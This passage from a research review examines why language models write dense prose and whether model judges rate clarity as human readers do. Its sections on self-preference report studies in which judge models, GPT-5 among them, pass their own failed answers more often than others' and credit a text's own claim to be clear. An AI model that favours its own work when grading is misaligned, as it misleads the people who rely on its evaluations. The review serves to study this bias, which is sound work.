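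They tested whether pressure on length could change a model's grammar. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is very small by current standards. It received a structured description of an event (who did what, to whom) and had to express it in one English sentence. Each event allowed two correct versions, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The reward was:

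reward = (1 if the sentence is correct and properly formatted, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens)

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and λ is the amount subtracted from the score for each one. If λ is 0.01, the seven-token version without "that" scores 0.93 and the eight-token version with it scores 0.92. The model made 16 attempts at each event, and training made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. Once all 16 were correct, their scores differed only because of length, so even a difference of 0.01 was enough for training to favour dropping "that".

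Some runs included a second penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model's habits. In theory, the best compromise between the two penalties is:

new odds of the short version = old odds × e^(λΔ/β)

Here Δ is the number of tokens saved, and β was either 0.04 or zero in the experiment. Suppose the original model used each version half the time and the short one saves one token. With β at 0.04, the formula predicts that the trained model will use the short version 56 percent of the time at λ = 0.01, 68 percent at 0.03 and 92 percent at 0.1. With β at zero, the formula has no finite answer, and the preference for the short version can keep growing as long as training continues.

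The results followed this pattern. With the drift penalty, the model used shorter versions more often as λ rose. Without it, any length penalty led every run to use the short version almost always, and more than 98 percent of the time for the two trained constructions with an optional "that". People, by contrast, keep or drop "that" depending on the context.

The runs with neither penalty are just as informative. Their use of the short version ended up anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the random starting conditions. Rewarding correctness alone let the style wander without pushing it towards density, so the explanation needs some pressure for brevity as well. (Training on correctness alone has also made mathematics solutions harder for people to read, as the section on training against a weaker model describes.)

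The researchers then tried constructions that had not appeared in training:

- The habit spread to other uses of optional "that", as in "was sure (that) the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so (that) we could follow along".
- "The old house's roof" gained on "the roof of the old house", but only in runs without the drift penalty.
- The model did not move from "in order to" towards "to", or from passive sentences towards shorter active ones.
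- It already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies" so strongly that there was little room for change.

The habit therefore spread, but mostly to constructions similar to those the model had practised. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammatical choices without any instruction to be brief. However, the short versions are all normal English and easy to understand. The experiment did not produce anything like "calendar it", and it did not train the model on stacked nouns or on inanimate subjects with animate verbs. We don't know whether the same pressure would produce these in a much larger model trained for much longer.

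The experiment also does not show what happened to Claude or GPT. Clark and colleagues could not observe those models in training, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept.

### Spreading information evenly

People may keep an optional "that" because it spreads information more evenly. In information theory, a word with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less expected words carry more information, and a word with a one in eight chance carries three bits. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers avoid putting too much information into any one word because the listener could not keep up.

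The sentence "she knew the answer was wrong" sounds at first as though she knew the answer, so "was" comes as a surprise. If a reader would give "was" a 1 in 32 chance at that point, the word carries five bits of information. Adding "that" after "knew" tells the reader earlier that a clause is coming. The word "that" might have a 1 in 8 chance (three bits) and "was" then a 1 in 4 chance (two bits), so the reader gets the same total in two smaller portions. A length penalty favors leaving "that" out, because it counts the extra word but not the surprise.

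Developers could train models to write evenly paced text. According to Clark and colleagues, Li and Xu proposed this in 2026 as a way to bring models' text closer to what people prefer. A language model can calculate the probabilities needed to score evenness, so nobody has to rate each text. But the score depends on how well that model predicts the text, and a model can draw on everything earlier in a long text, while people forget much of it. Clark and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models' predictions often matched people's reading times less well than smaller models' did. An evenly paced explanation can also leave out a step, and the hypothesis gives no reason to add it.

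### No reward for clarity, or no idea what the reader needs?

An engineer who fine-tunes Claude at Anthropic explains the dense prose slightly differently. The engineer said that after Opus 4.6 the company put more emphasis on mathematics and code, and that the models also had a lot of training in writing technical explanations for other AI models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差*, September 2026). A model can hold far more in its working memory than a person can, so a style that suits a model will seem overloaded to people.

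The reward in Clark and colleagues' hypothesis involves no reader, whereas the reader in the engineer's account is another model. Either could produce dense text, and both could contribute. The engineer's remedy is to reward concise explanations that people can easily follow, and to do this more as training in mathematics and code increases. He said that Opus 5.5 strikes a better balance, but didn't claim that it writes better than Opus 4.6. Clark and colleagues measured lower scores for Opus 5.5, which fits this account but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic changed many other things between the two models.

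Both explanations differ from the curse of knowledge, which is a failure of judgement. A model might write densely because its training never rewarded clarity, and still recognise the problem if asked. Zhang's role-playing models had a similar gap between what they could state about a character's knowledge and how they wrote its lines. Clark and colleagues did not ask their models to judge their own text, so their study cannot show how often models write densely but can recognise the problem.

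The right fix depends on whether the model can recognise dense text. If it can, asking it to check and revise a draft may be enough, and a reward for clarity could train it to do this without being asked. If it misjudges the reader, checking won't catch the problem, and the model needs better information about what readers know.

Some sentences have both problems. When Opus 5 wrote that every test "was verified red against the original", it apparently meant that the new tests fail on the old code. "Verified red" is a rare phrase, and a model that favoured plain wording could easily replace it. But a reader new to programming would still wonder why anyone wants a test to fail. A test for a bug should fail while the bug is still there, and a model will explain this only if it recognises that the reader doesn't know it.

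## Do models rate clarity as people do, and do they favour their own text?

Asking a model to check its own drafts for clarity will only help if its ratings resemble those of readers. Researchers have tested this by having people and models score the same texts. (Whether readers also understand more of a text that scores well is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

### Readability formulas and science summaries

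Long before language models, people scored texts automatically with readability formulas. The most popular one in research on plain-language summaries is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 9.9, so it should suit a tenth-grader. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, not whether the text explains its terms or even whether its words are in a sensible order.

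*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared scores from eight readability formulas and five language models with people's ratings of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. Experts wrote some of the summaries and GPT-3 wrote the others. Readers rated each summary for ease of reading from 1 to 5. Flesch–Kincaid had a correlation of only 0.16 with the average ratings, and the best formula, Dale–Chall, had 0.37. The language models' correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, with Llama 3.3 70B the highest.

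One summary describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers gave it 4.05 on average and the models gave it 4 or 4.5, but six of the eight formulas put it at college level or above. The disease has a long name, and none of the formulas account for the explanation that follows it ("a very serious lung disease"). Formulas can also rate a text as easier than it is. Flesch–Kincaid placed a medical abstract about glycochenodeoxycholic acid at tenth grade, apparently because abbreviations such as GCDC count as short words, while Llama gave the abstract 1 out of 5.

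Llama also passed a coarse check on ten larger collections of summaries. Its ratings averaged 4.40 for summaries written for children and 1.31 for abstracts of computer science papers. The Flesch–Kincaid formula ranked those abstracts as the second most readable of the ten collections.

A correlation of 0.56 leaves about two thirds of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. With only 60 summaries, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.36 to 0.71. Cachola and colleagues also reported the best of three prompts, chosen on the same 60 summaries, which slightly inflates the models' scores. The sample is large enough to show that models do better than Flesch–Kincaid, but too small to show which model is best. On a measure of agreement based only on rank order, Llama 3.3 70B came fourth of the five.

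### Ratings of explanations

Four other studies used explanations rather than summaries. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues had people and models rate explanations of why a classifier assigned an iris flower to one of two species. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, models explained their own answers before and after quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, used explanations of why a computer program fails a test. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, used explanations of why a streaming service recommended a film.

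| Study | Texts | People | Model judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachola and colleagues | 60 science summaries | Several per summary | 5 | Correlation of 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Wang and colleagues | Two kinds of explanation, and none, for six flowers | 38 | 2 | No significant difference in average understandability for the two real kinds |
| *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* | Explanations by 12 versions of Qwen2.5 | 48 | 3 | Highest correlation on coherence of prose 0.50, not significant |
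| Porbeck and colleagues | 24 explanations of eight bugs | 12 | 3 | Same verdict in 74% of cases on clarity and 58% on brevity |
| Wardatzky and colleagues | 100 film explanations | 216 | 14 | Highest rank correlation 0.41 |

The film study is the largest of these. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Grok 4.1 Fast reached 0.41, so it agreed with people on roughly 70 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Larger models tended to be closer to people, and Wardatzky and colleagues recommend models with at least 120 billion parameters. But the correlation covers six statements, and some of these, such as whether the film suits the rater's taste, have little to do with clarity. The closest to perceived clarity is "The explanation helps me understand why I saw this recommendation."

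The quantization study seems to contradict this, because it found no statistically significant correlation between judges and people. However, the reported figures are consistent with a calculation on only 12 data points, one average for each version of Qwen2.5. With 12 points, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant, so even the 0.56 that Llama achieved on science summaries would not have been. The highest correlation for the coherence of prose explanations was 0.50, from GPT-OSS-120B, and the true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to above 0.8. The researchers are right that their results don't justify replacing people with judges, but the sample is too small to show that judges and people disagree.

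The flower study is also weak evidence. It found no significant difference between people's and models' average ratings of the statement "I understand this explanation, which thereby aids in my decision-making" when there was an explanation to rate. GPT-4o's ratings did differ significantly from people's when there was none. But two raters can have the same average while disagreeing about every text, and Wang and colleagues did not report how closely the ratings were correlated. The study also used only six flowers and two kinds of explanation, so it could hardly test whether models rank explanations in the same order as people.

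### Models are often more lenient

The judges rated the failure explanations much more leniently than people did. Each rater passed or failed an explanation on several criteria, including whether it set out a clear chain from cause to failure and whether it was brief enough.

| Share of verdicts that were passes | People | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 78% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
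| Brevity | 58% | 84% | 88% | 99% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable proxy for people on clarity, because the two gave the same verdict 74 percent of the time. But a judge that passed every explanation would have matched people 78 percent of the time, because people passed 78 percent of the explanations on clarity. On brevity, it would have matched people 58 percent of the time, the same as the real judges.

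The study could not have shown much skill at spotting unclear text. The published consistency figures imply that each of the 24 explanations was passed on clarity by at least half of the 12 people, so a judge could not have done better than to pass them all. Brevity left some room to show skill, since a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched 67 percent of people's verdicts, and none of the three judges came close.

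The quantization study shows a similar gap for prose. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the coherence of the explanations 3.1 on average, while the three judges averaged 4.6, 4.8 and 4.8. DeepSeek-R1 gave seven of the 12 versions of Qwen2.5 a perfect average, so its scores can't be used to rank those seven.

But model judges are sometimes stricter than people. The same study also collected counterfactual examples, in which a model shows the smallest change to the input that would have changed its answer. People again rated coherence at 3.1, and the judges' ratings ranged from 2.8 to 3.7. The judges rated trustworthiness lower than people did, at 1.8 to 2.7 against 3.4. In the film study, the models' and people's average ratings were within a tenth of a point of each other for four of the five kinds of explanation. For the fifth, a single bare sentence, the models' average was half a point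 lower. Smaller models gave higher ratings than larger ones.

So the leniency may be specific to fluent prose that works through a problem. This makes self-assessment harder, because most model explanations are written that way. A judge that gives nearly all of them a 4 or 5 is badly calibrated, so the writer learns very little from a high score.

### People disagree more than models do

The 12 people who read the failure explanations did not reach a unanimous verdict on the brevity of any of the 24. When Porbeck and colleagues asked each judge the same question 12 times, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same answer every time for 92 percent of the explanations, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 83 percent. (GPT-5 mini managed only 33 percent.)

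Different models agree with each other more than different people do. In the film study, the rank correlation between two models averaged 0.66. Between two people who had rated the same kind of explanation, it averaged from 0.08 to 0.24, depending on the kind. The human raters disagreed even about explanations that the models had rated very consistently.

Some of the human disagreement is noise, such as a tired rater or someone who avoids the ends of the scale. Some of it presumably reflects real differences between readers, which a model's ratings leave out. If an explanation of a film recommendation mentions a "knowledge graph", a programmer might give it 5 for clarity and a retired nurse 2, for an average of 3.5. A model that returns 3.5 or 4 every time is close to the average, but the writer can't tell from its rating that a whole group of readers is lost. Running the model more often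 won't help, because the repeated answers all come from one rater. So although Wang and colleagues ran each of their models 38 times to match their 38 participants, the samples are not comparable.

Asking the judge to rate for a particular kind of reader might recover some of this variety, as it did for Acquaye and colleagues' simulated pupils. The judges in the studies above were given at most a brief description of the reader, such as "an adult" for the science summaries or someone choosing a film on a Friday evening.

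### Longer explanations score higher

In the film study, people and models both preferred dense, detailed text, and the models did so more strongly. Ratings rose with the number of words, with a correlation of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. Harder texts also got higher ratings. Ratings had a correlation of −0.31 for people and −0.53 for models with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula related to the grade-level one but on which easier texts score higher.

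Longer explanations may have scored higher because they contained more information, so padding an explanation would not necessarily raise its score. The shortest kind averaged 28 words and gave only a bare reason for the recommendation, while the others added information, often about films the user had already seen. People rated the shortest kind 3.1, against 3.5 or 3.6 for the others, so it could account for much of the correlation between length and score. Separating length from content would require lengthening explanations without adding information.

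Another result suggests that models respond partly to how an explanation is framed. Some of the prompts told the writing model that its goal was to make the recommender more transparent. Both people and the model judges rated the resulting explanations as more transparent, but only the judges also rated them higher for helping the user understand the recommendation. The judges may treat a text's claim to be clear as evidence that it is clear.

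The judges were also more lenient than people about the length of the failure explanations, passing about 90 percent of them on brevity where people passed only 58 percent. A model can take in a long explanation without effort, and these results give no sign that the judges allow for readers who can't. Unlike the length penalty in Clark and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a model for high scores from such judges would push it towards longer answers, though not obviously clearer ones.

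### When the judge wrote the text

In most of these comparisons, the judge scored text by another model or a person. A model that judges its own text may also show self-preference, which means scoring its own work above equally good text by others.

GPT-5 mini judged its own text here, since it wrote all 24 failure explanations and was also one of the three judges. It was the strictest of the three, which is mildly reassuring, but it may rate all texts strictly, and we can't tell without texts by other authors.

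The simplest way to measure self-preference is to subtract the average score a judge gives other models from the average it gives itself. But the judge's own answers may deserve the higher score because they are better written. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own text with independent "gold" judgements of the same text. If a judge gives its own answer 9 and the gold judgement is 7, the excess is two points. However, a lenient judge that adds two points to every model's answers would have the same excess without favouring its own.

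Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, deal with leniency by using a ratio. They take texts that fail some criterion and count how often the judge wrongly passes them:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that passes 30 percent of its own failures and 20 percent of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is 1 whenever the two percentages are equal, even if both are high.

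Twelve models then judged one another's work. On instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, though only two were significantly so. On computer code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. The second figure is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures. (It cannot have passed more than 5 percent of them, or the ratio could not reach 20.)

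The third task, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that people wrote. GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, and it scored itself more than four points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict. Self-preference is common, but five of the 12 models showed the reverse, with ratios below 1. The lowest was Llama 4 Maverick at 0.71, which judged its own failures noticeably more harshly than those of other models.

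### How much of it is uncertainty?

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer by chance, because a model that got a question wrong often can't recognise the correct answer when shown it. It might be just as likely to choose anyone else's wrong answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge model had given the worse of two answers, and measured the probability that it would vote for its own. Then they replaced its answer with a different model's bad answer to the same question, and measured the probability that the judge would vote for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

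On a reading test, Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 30 percent and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of 36.5 percent, so if anything it was biased against its own answers. Across nine datasets and 16 models, uncertainty about which answer was right accounted for about 90 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. In 44 percent of the experiments, correcting for this uncertainty left no self-preference or made it negative.

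The self-preference that remains after the correction may be a bigger problem in more capable models. On a set of open-ended requests, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models had none, but it was 5 percentage points for the 7B model, 9 for the 14B and 12 for the 32B. These are all old models now, and the trend comes from one family on one dataset.

Pombal and colleagues applied a similar control to a newer model, comparing only HealthBench criteria that both GPT-5 and a second model had failed, so that the failures were about equally hard to spot. GPT-5 was still 1.3 times as likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was its own rather than GPT-OSS-120B's, and 1.5 times as likely when the second model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so uncertainty doesn't explain all of its preference for its own answers.

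### Self-preference on clarity

These experiments show that models favour their own text when judging overall quality, code correctness and instruction-following, but none tests clarity separately. The closest result comes from HealthBench, where self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. Vague criteria plausibly give a judge more room to favour its own text, and "explains this clearly" is vaguer than "no commas".

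The HealthBench result is weak evidence about clarity, though, because communication also includes things such as tone, and the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five models, not from patients or doctors. If all five models overlooked the same confusing sentence, the method would record no error. The judges do share mistakes. On code tests that every model had failed, they agreed more often than chance about which failures to pass.

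Self-preference was also much more severe when judges compared two texts side by side than when they checked a single text against a list or gave it a score. A model is therefore most at risk of this bias when it has to choose between its own explanation and a teacher's. When it chooses between two of its own drafts, a preference for its own work cannot favour either.

### Knowing the author

A model could favour its own text because it recognises it, or because someone has told it who the author is. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by having models judge selections instead of text, so that writing style could not affect the result. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared and they slightly favoured others' selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own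 raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

When text has a recognisable style, judges also seem to favour their own more if they recognise it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each text. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.9 when the judges recognised their own texts and 0.7 when they did not.

When a model rates a draft it has just written in the same conversation, the earlier text identifies it as the author, as a truthful label would. Pasting the draft into a new conversation without saying who wrote it is an easy precaution that would remove this information, but the draft would still be in the model's own style.

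### Predictable text and the curse of knowledge

A judge might also favour its own text without knowing who wrote it. Models write by choosing words to which they assign high probability, so a model's own text is usually easy for it to predict. If judges give higher scores to predictable text, they will favour their own text and that of similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) credits Wataoka and colleagues (2024) with linking self-preference to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per word, using the same bits as in uniform information density. A text that averages three bits per word has a perplexity of 8, as if the model had to choose among eight equally likely words each time.

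This would be one way for the curse of knowledge to affect judgements of clarity. Suppose an explanation goes straight from 3x + 5 = 20 to x = 5. To a model that can solve the equation immediately, "x = 5" is highly predictable. A pupil who has just started algebra could not have predicted it, and needs to see the 5 subtracted and the 15 divided by 3. If the judge treats predictable text as clear, it won't mark the explanation down for the missing steps. Camerer and colleagues' informed subjects may have made a similar mistake with the remark about the acquisition.

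The evidence that predictability causes self-preference is mixed. Pombal and colleagues grouped texts by how predictable each judge found them, then compared the judge's own texts with equally predictable ones by other models. If predictability fully explained self-preference, the self-preference ratio should have fallen to 1. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, it was 1.48 for code and 1.03 for medical conversations. So something besides predictability leads judges to favour their own code. Almost no self-preference remained on medical conversations, but these nine judges had shown little there to begin with. Few of the judges' own texts were in the least predictable groups, which is consistent with the idea that models find their own text more predictable, but it means the comparison is reliable only for predictable text.

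Self-preference may be the wrong thing to measure for clarity. The judge could predict the missing algebra just as easily if another capable model or a mathematician had left it out. It would then overrate all three explanations equally, and its self-preference ratio would be exactly 1. A panel of different models would also overrate them if every model could solve the equation. A model choosing between two of its own drafts has no author to favour, but it might still pick the draft that skips more steps.

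A direct test would need pairs of explanations that readers find equally clear but that differ in how predictable they are to a model. If the model rated the more predictable one as clearer, that would be good evidence for the mechanism. The perplexity experiments described here used scores for code and medical advice, so they don't settle the question.

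## Do people understand better when a model judges a text clear?

No published study seems to have fully tested whether a model can judge how well people will understand its own explanations. In such a test, a model would write an explanation and predict how well a specified type of reader would do on a quiz about it, and real readers would then take the quiz. The closest studies either compare a model's ratings of another model's text with readers' quiz scores, or test readers on text from a system that developers tuned to score well with a model judge.

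### A model's ratings against readers' quiz scores

In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, turn the abstracts of 20 research papers into news articles. They tested two versions of each article, each written by a differently prepared copy of the model. Online participants answered six questions about a topic, read one article, and then answered the same questions again without looking back at the article. Every question had an "I do not know" option.

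The main measure was the share of the missing answers that a reader picked up:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A reader who answers two of six questions correctly beforehand and five afterwards has learned three of the four answers they were missing, which is a normalised gain of 0.75.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same 40 articles from 1 to 5 for clarity and for expected learning. For expected learning, it read the quiz questions and judged how many someone at high-school level could answer from the article alone. The rank correlation with readers' normalised gain was only 0.09 for its clarity ratings and only 0.17 for its ratings of expected learning. With so few articles, the true correlations could plausibly range from −0.22 to 0.39 for clarity and from −0.23 to 0.51 for expected learning.

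So there is no sign here that Claude could tell which articles people would learn more from, but the test was hard to pass. The articles were all fairly good. Readers rated both versions about 4.1 out of 5 for clarity and got more than 85 percent of the questions right after reading either. Each article also had only about 16 readers, so its score was noisy, and even a perfect judge would have had a correlation well below 1.

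Claude's clarity ratings didn't match people's in this study either (a correlation of 0.01 on 20 articles). This is unusual, since *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found that model judges were among the best automatic measures at matching people's ratings on five other collections of text. The low correlation with learning may therefore be due as much to these particular articles as to any general gap between ratings and comprehension. Claude wrote none of the articles, so it was not judging its own writing.

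*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) used eye movements to measure how easily adults read texts and compared the results with readability scores, controlling for differences in content. Frontier models, traditional formulas and commercial systems used in schools all predicted reading ease poorly. The simple word properties that psycholinguists use to predict reading times did better. This held for native and non-native speakers. However, people can read a sentence quickly and misunderstand it, so reading ease is not a reliable measure of comprehension.

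### Summaries that people rated alike

Readers in another study rated two kinds of text similarly but understood one of them better. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a plain-language summary written by a person, and used GPT-4 to write six more summaries of each. One prompt set no particular goal, four each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and the last asked for all four.

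The 150 readers had no medical training. After reading a summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results, with the summary still in view, and gave it ratings from 1 to 5. They rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as the human ones. The only significant difference was that the versions written to be informative got lower marks for background information. Yet people answered significantly more questions correctly when they had read the human summary. (When they later wrote down what they remembered, there was no significant difference.)

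Readability formulas predicted the wrong result, placing all six GPT-4 versions at an easier grade level than the human summaries. When GPT-4 was asked for simplicity, its summaries got the lowest simplicity ratings of all, though not significantly lower than the human ones.

Readers' ratings still carried some information about comprehension. When a reader rated a summary one standard deviation simpler (a typical distance from the average), that reader's quiz score tended to be about 3.7 percentage points higher. For ratings of background information, the difference was 4.5 points. Readers seem to have answered the questions before rating simplicity, which may have made those ratings better informed than usual. Even so, the ratings were not informative enough to show that one group of summaries informed people better than the others.

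The participants were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and many of their answers were unreliable. For the analysis of ratings, Guo and colleagues kept only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses, dropping people who failed an attention question or whose time was outside the middle half. The time rule alone removes about half the responses, including those of slow, careful readers. Results for the full set were in the same direction, so the filter probably did not create the pattern. But the comparison between human and GPT-4 summaries used all 1,346 responses, including many from people who may not have read the text properly.

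### What asking questions can detect

Guo and colleagues also tested whether ten automatic measures could predict readers' quiz scores. Some of these count words shared with a reference text, and others use a language model's probabilities. None was a model's direct rating of clarity, so the results provide little evidence about model judges like those in the previous section.

Of the ten measures tested, only QAEval significantly predicted comprehension after correction for multiple tests. Its coefficient was 0.039 (p = 0.035), meaning that readers of a summary one standard deviation higher on QAEval scored about 3.9 points higher on the quiz. Two measures of how well the sentences fit together nearly reached significance, with coefficients of 0.033 and 0.032 and p-values of 0.053, so QAEval did only slightly better. Perplexity was not significantly related to comprehension, but it was calculated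 with GPT-2, a very old model.

QAEval generates questions and answers from a reference text, and a question-answering model then tries to find the answers in the summary. This could work where surface scores fail, because a comprehension quiz for people also depends on particular facts. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure but did not prevent strokes. A summary that omits the stroke result can still have short sentences, familiar words and most of the wording of a good summary, so readability formulas and word-overlap scores will rate it well. A reader who is asked whether the drug prevents strokes won't find the answer there, and neither will a question-answering model.

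There is a more mundane explanation, though. Llama-3-70B wrote the readers' questions, which were the same for all seven versions of a summary, but Guo and colleagues do not say which text it worked from. If it worked from the human summary, that summary would contain the answers, while GPT-4's versions might not. QAEval's reference text was probably the human summary too. If both used the human summary, the quiz and QAEval were both partly measuring how much a summary had in common with it, which favored the human summaries. If Llama-3 worked from the abstract instead, the human summaries had no such advantage, and because they were the shortest versions, they were perhaps the most likely to leave an answer out.

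Even with fair questions, this method only shows that a model can find the answer in the text. If a summary says that the drug "had no effect on the incidence of cerebrovascular events", a model can answer the question about strokes, but many patients can't.

### Rewriting text to please a model judge

In the largest trial so far, people understood texts better when a model had simplified them. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, recruited 4,563 people to read passages from 31 texts in six subjects. Some saw the original, some a version simplified by Google's Gemini, and some both. People could not take tests in subjects they had a background in. Researchers wrote two multiple-choice questions for each passage without seeing the simplified versions.

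Readers of the originals got 44.3 percent of the questions right, and readers of the simplified texts got 48.2 percent. This gain of 3.9 points (plausible range 1.6 to 6.3) was about the same when people could not look back at the text, but it varied widely by subject.

| Subject | Change in correct answers with simplified text | Significant rise in confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research articles | +14.6 points | Yes |
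| Finance | +5.5 points | Yes |
| Aerospace and computer science | +3.8 points | No |
| Law | +3.5 points | Yes |
| Biology; literature and philosophy | About −2 points on average (implied by the overall figure) | Yes, in both |

The smaller changes are uncertain because each group had only about 130 readers per subject. The medical gain is much more certain, with a range of 8.7 to 20.6 points. One medical passage described a disease that combines scarring of the lungs with emphysema. The simplified version explained both conditions in a few words and replaced "gas exchange is impaired" with a statement that the lungs can't exchange gases properly. Correct answers to a question about what happens to patients' lungs rose by 38 points.

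Model judges had a large part in developing this system. One version of Gemini rated the readability of each simplified text from 1 to 10. Another broke the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the new version, and assigned penalties for errors, with larger penalties for invented facts than for lost details. Gemini then used the results to improve the simplifying model's instructions. After 824 rounds the scores had stopped improving, and the researchers chose one of the best sets of instructions.

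The judges therefore improved the general instructions and did not check each passage before a reader saw it. The trial also can't show how much they contributed, because every simplified text that people read came from the finished system. A group reading texts that Gemini produced with the original instructions would have separated the effect of the judging from that of the rewriting. The original instructions might have raised scores by nearly as much as the final ones.

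The researchers had tuned the readability judge on people's ratings of 129 pairs of texts, so its scores estimate how clear people find a text. Guidroz and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's scores for the 31 texts and how well people understood them.

Soós and colleagues used a simpler kind of self-revision for one of their two sets of articles. Qwen3-4B wrote a draft and then revised it with instructions to act as a strict editor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the revised articles above single drafts, so the researchers used the revised articles as their strongest baseline. But they didn't test readers on the single drafts. Since Claude's ratings barely tracked what readers learned, its higher ratings for the revised articles are weak evidence that revising helped readers.

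### Why the two large studies differ

GPT-4's summaries did worse than human text in one study, while Gemini's did better in the other. The main reason is probably that the human texts in the Gemini study were harder to understand. The researchers in that study had favoured texts they expected people to find challenging, such as medical papers and housing contracts. GPT-4's summaries were compared with summaries that people had written for the public.

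The tasks differed too. GPT-4 had to summarise an abstract, so the quiz could ask about something it had left out. Gemini had to keep all the information, and one of its judges penalised it for losing any. GPT-4 also worked from a single set of instructions with no feedback, whereas Gemini's instructions had gone through hundreds of rounds of revision. Any of these differences could explain part of the result, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

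A smaller study, *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes* (Mannhardt, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues, 2024), also found that GPT-4 could help when the original was hard for patients. In the study, 200 women over 40 read doctors' notes about breast cancer and answered questions about what the patient should do next. They scored significantly higher when they also had help from GPT-4, such as a simplified version and definitions of medical terms. No model judged how clear the help was. Clinicians checked the help for false or misleading statements and found some, which the researchers corrected for participants at the end.

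### A simulated reader as the judge

Instead of asking a model for a rating, researchers can have it take the quiz in a reader's place. The obvious problem is that the model knows too much. When Soós and colleagues simply had GPT-4o mini answer their questions, it got 92 percent right and never chose "I do not know". People in the comparison data got 35 percent right and chose "I do not know" 24 percent of the time. Telling the model to act as various kinds of student lowered its score only to 90 percent, much as role-play barely changed accuracy in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*

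Other changes made more difference:

| What the simulated reader did | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Acted as one of five kinds of student | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Also answered from a short memory of the text | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Could also choose "I do not know" | 53% | 9% | 39% |
| Also gave a probability for each answer, with one drawn at random | 38% | 31% | 31% |
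| *Real people* | *35%* | *41%* | *24%* |

In the memory step, the model wrote down what a reader would retain from the text and then answered questions from those notes, so it couldn't search the text for answers as a model does in a question-answering measure. But it could still draw on its own knowledge, and the simulated students knew more before reading than the real ones did.

Matching people's overall scores is easier than predicting which text they will learn more from. Across topics, the simulated and real gains were only weakly correlated. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of research on AI tutors, argues that researchers should check a simulated learner against the behaviour its use depends on. A simulated reader used to choose between drafts needs to rank texts correctly, and it is doubtful that this one can.

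Soós and colleagues nevertheless used it to choose training material. They collected news articles written by another model, kept those from which the simulated readers had learned something, and trained Qwen3-4B on them. The trained Qwen3-4B wrote the second set of articles in their test of readers. People who read its articles got 88.1 percent of the questions right, compared with 85.5 percent for people who read the revised drafts. Their normalised gain was 0.78 against 0.72, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.048). Scores rose by 45.7 and 44.6 points after reading, and the difference between these gains was not significant.

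It isn't clear whether the simulated reader caused this improvement, because training on another model's articles might have helped even without choosing among them. The researchers also trained a model on the unselected articles, and its gain was slightly smaller (0.149 against 0.168). However, they compared the two models using only simulated readers, and no people read the articles written by the model trained without selection.

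### When readers only feel that they understand

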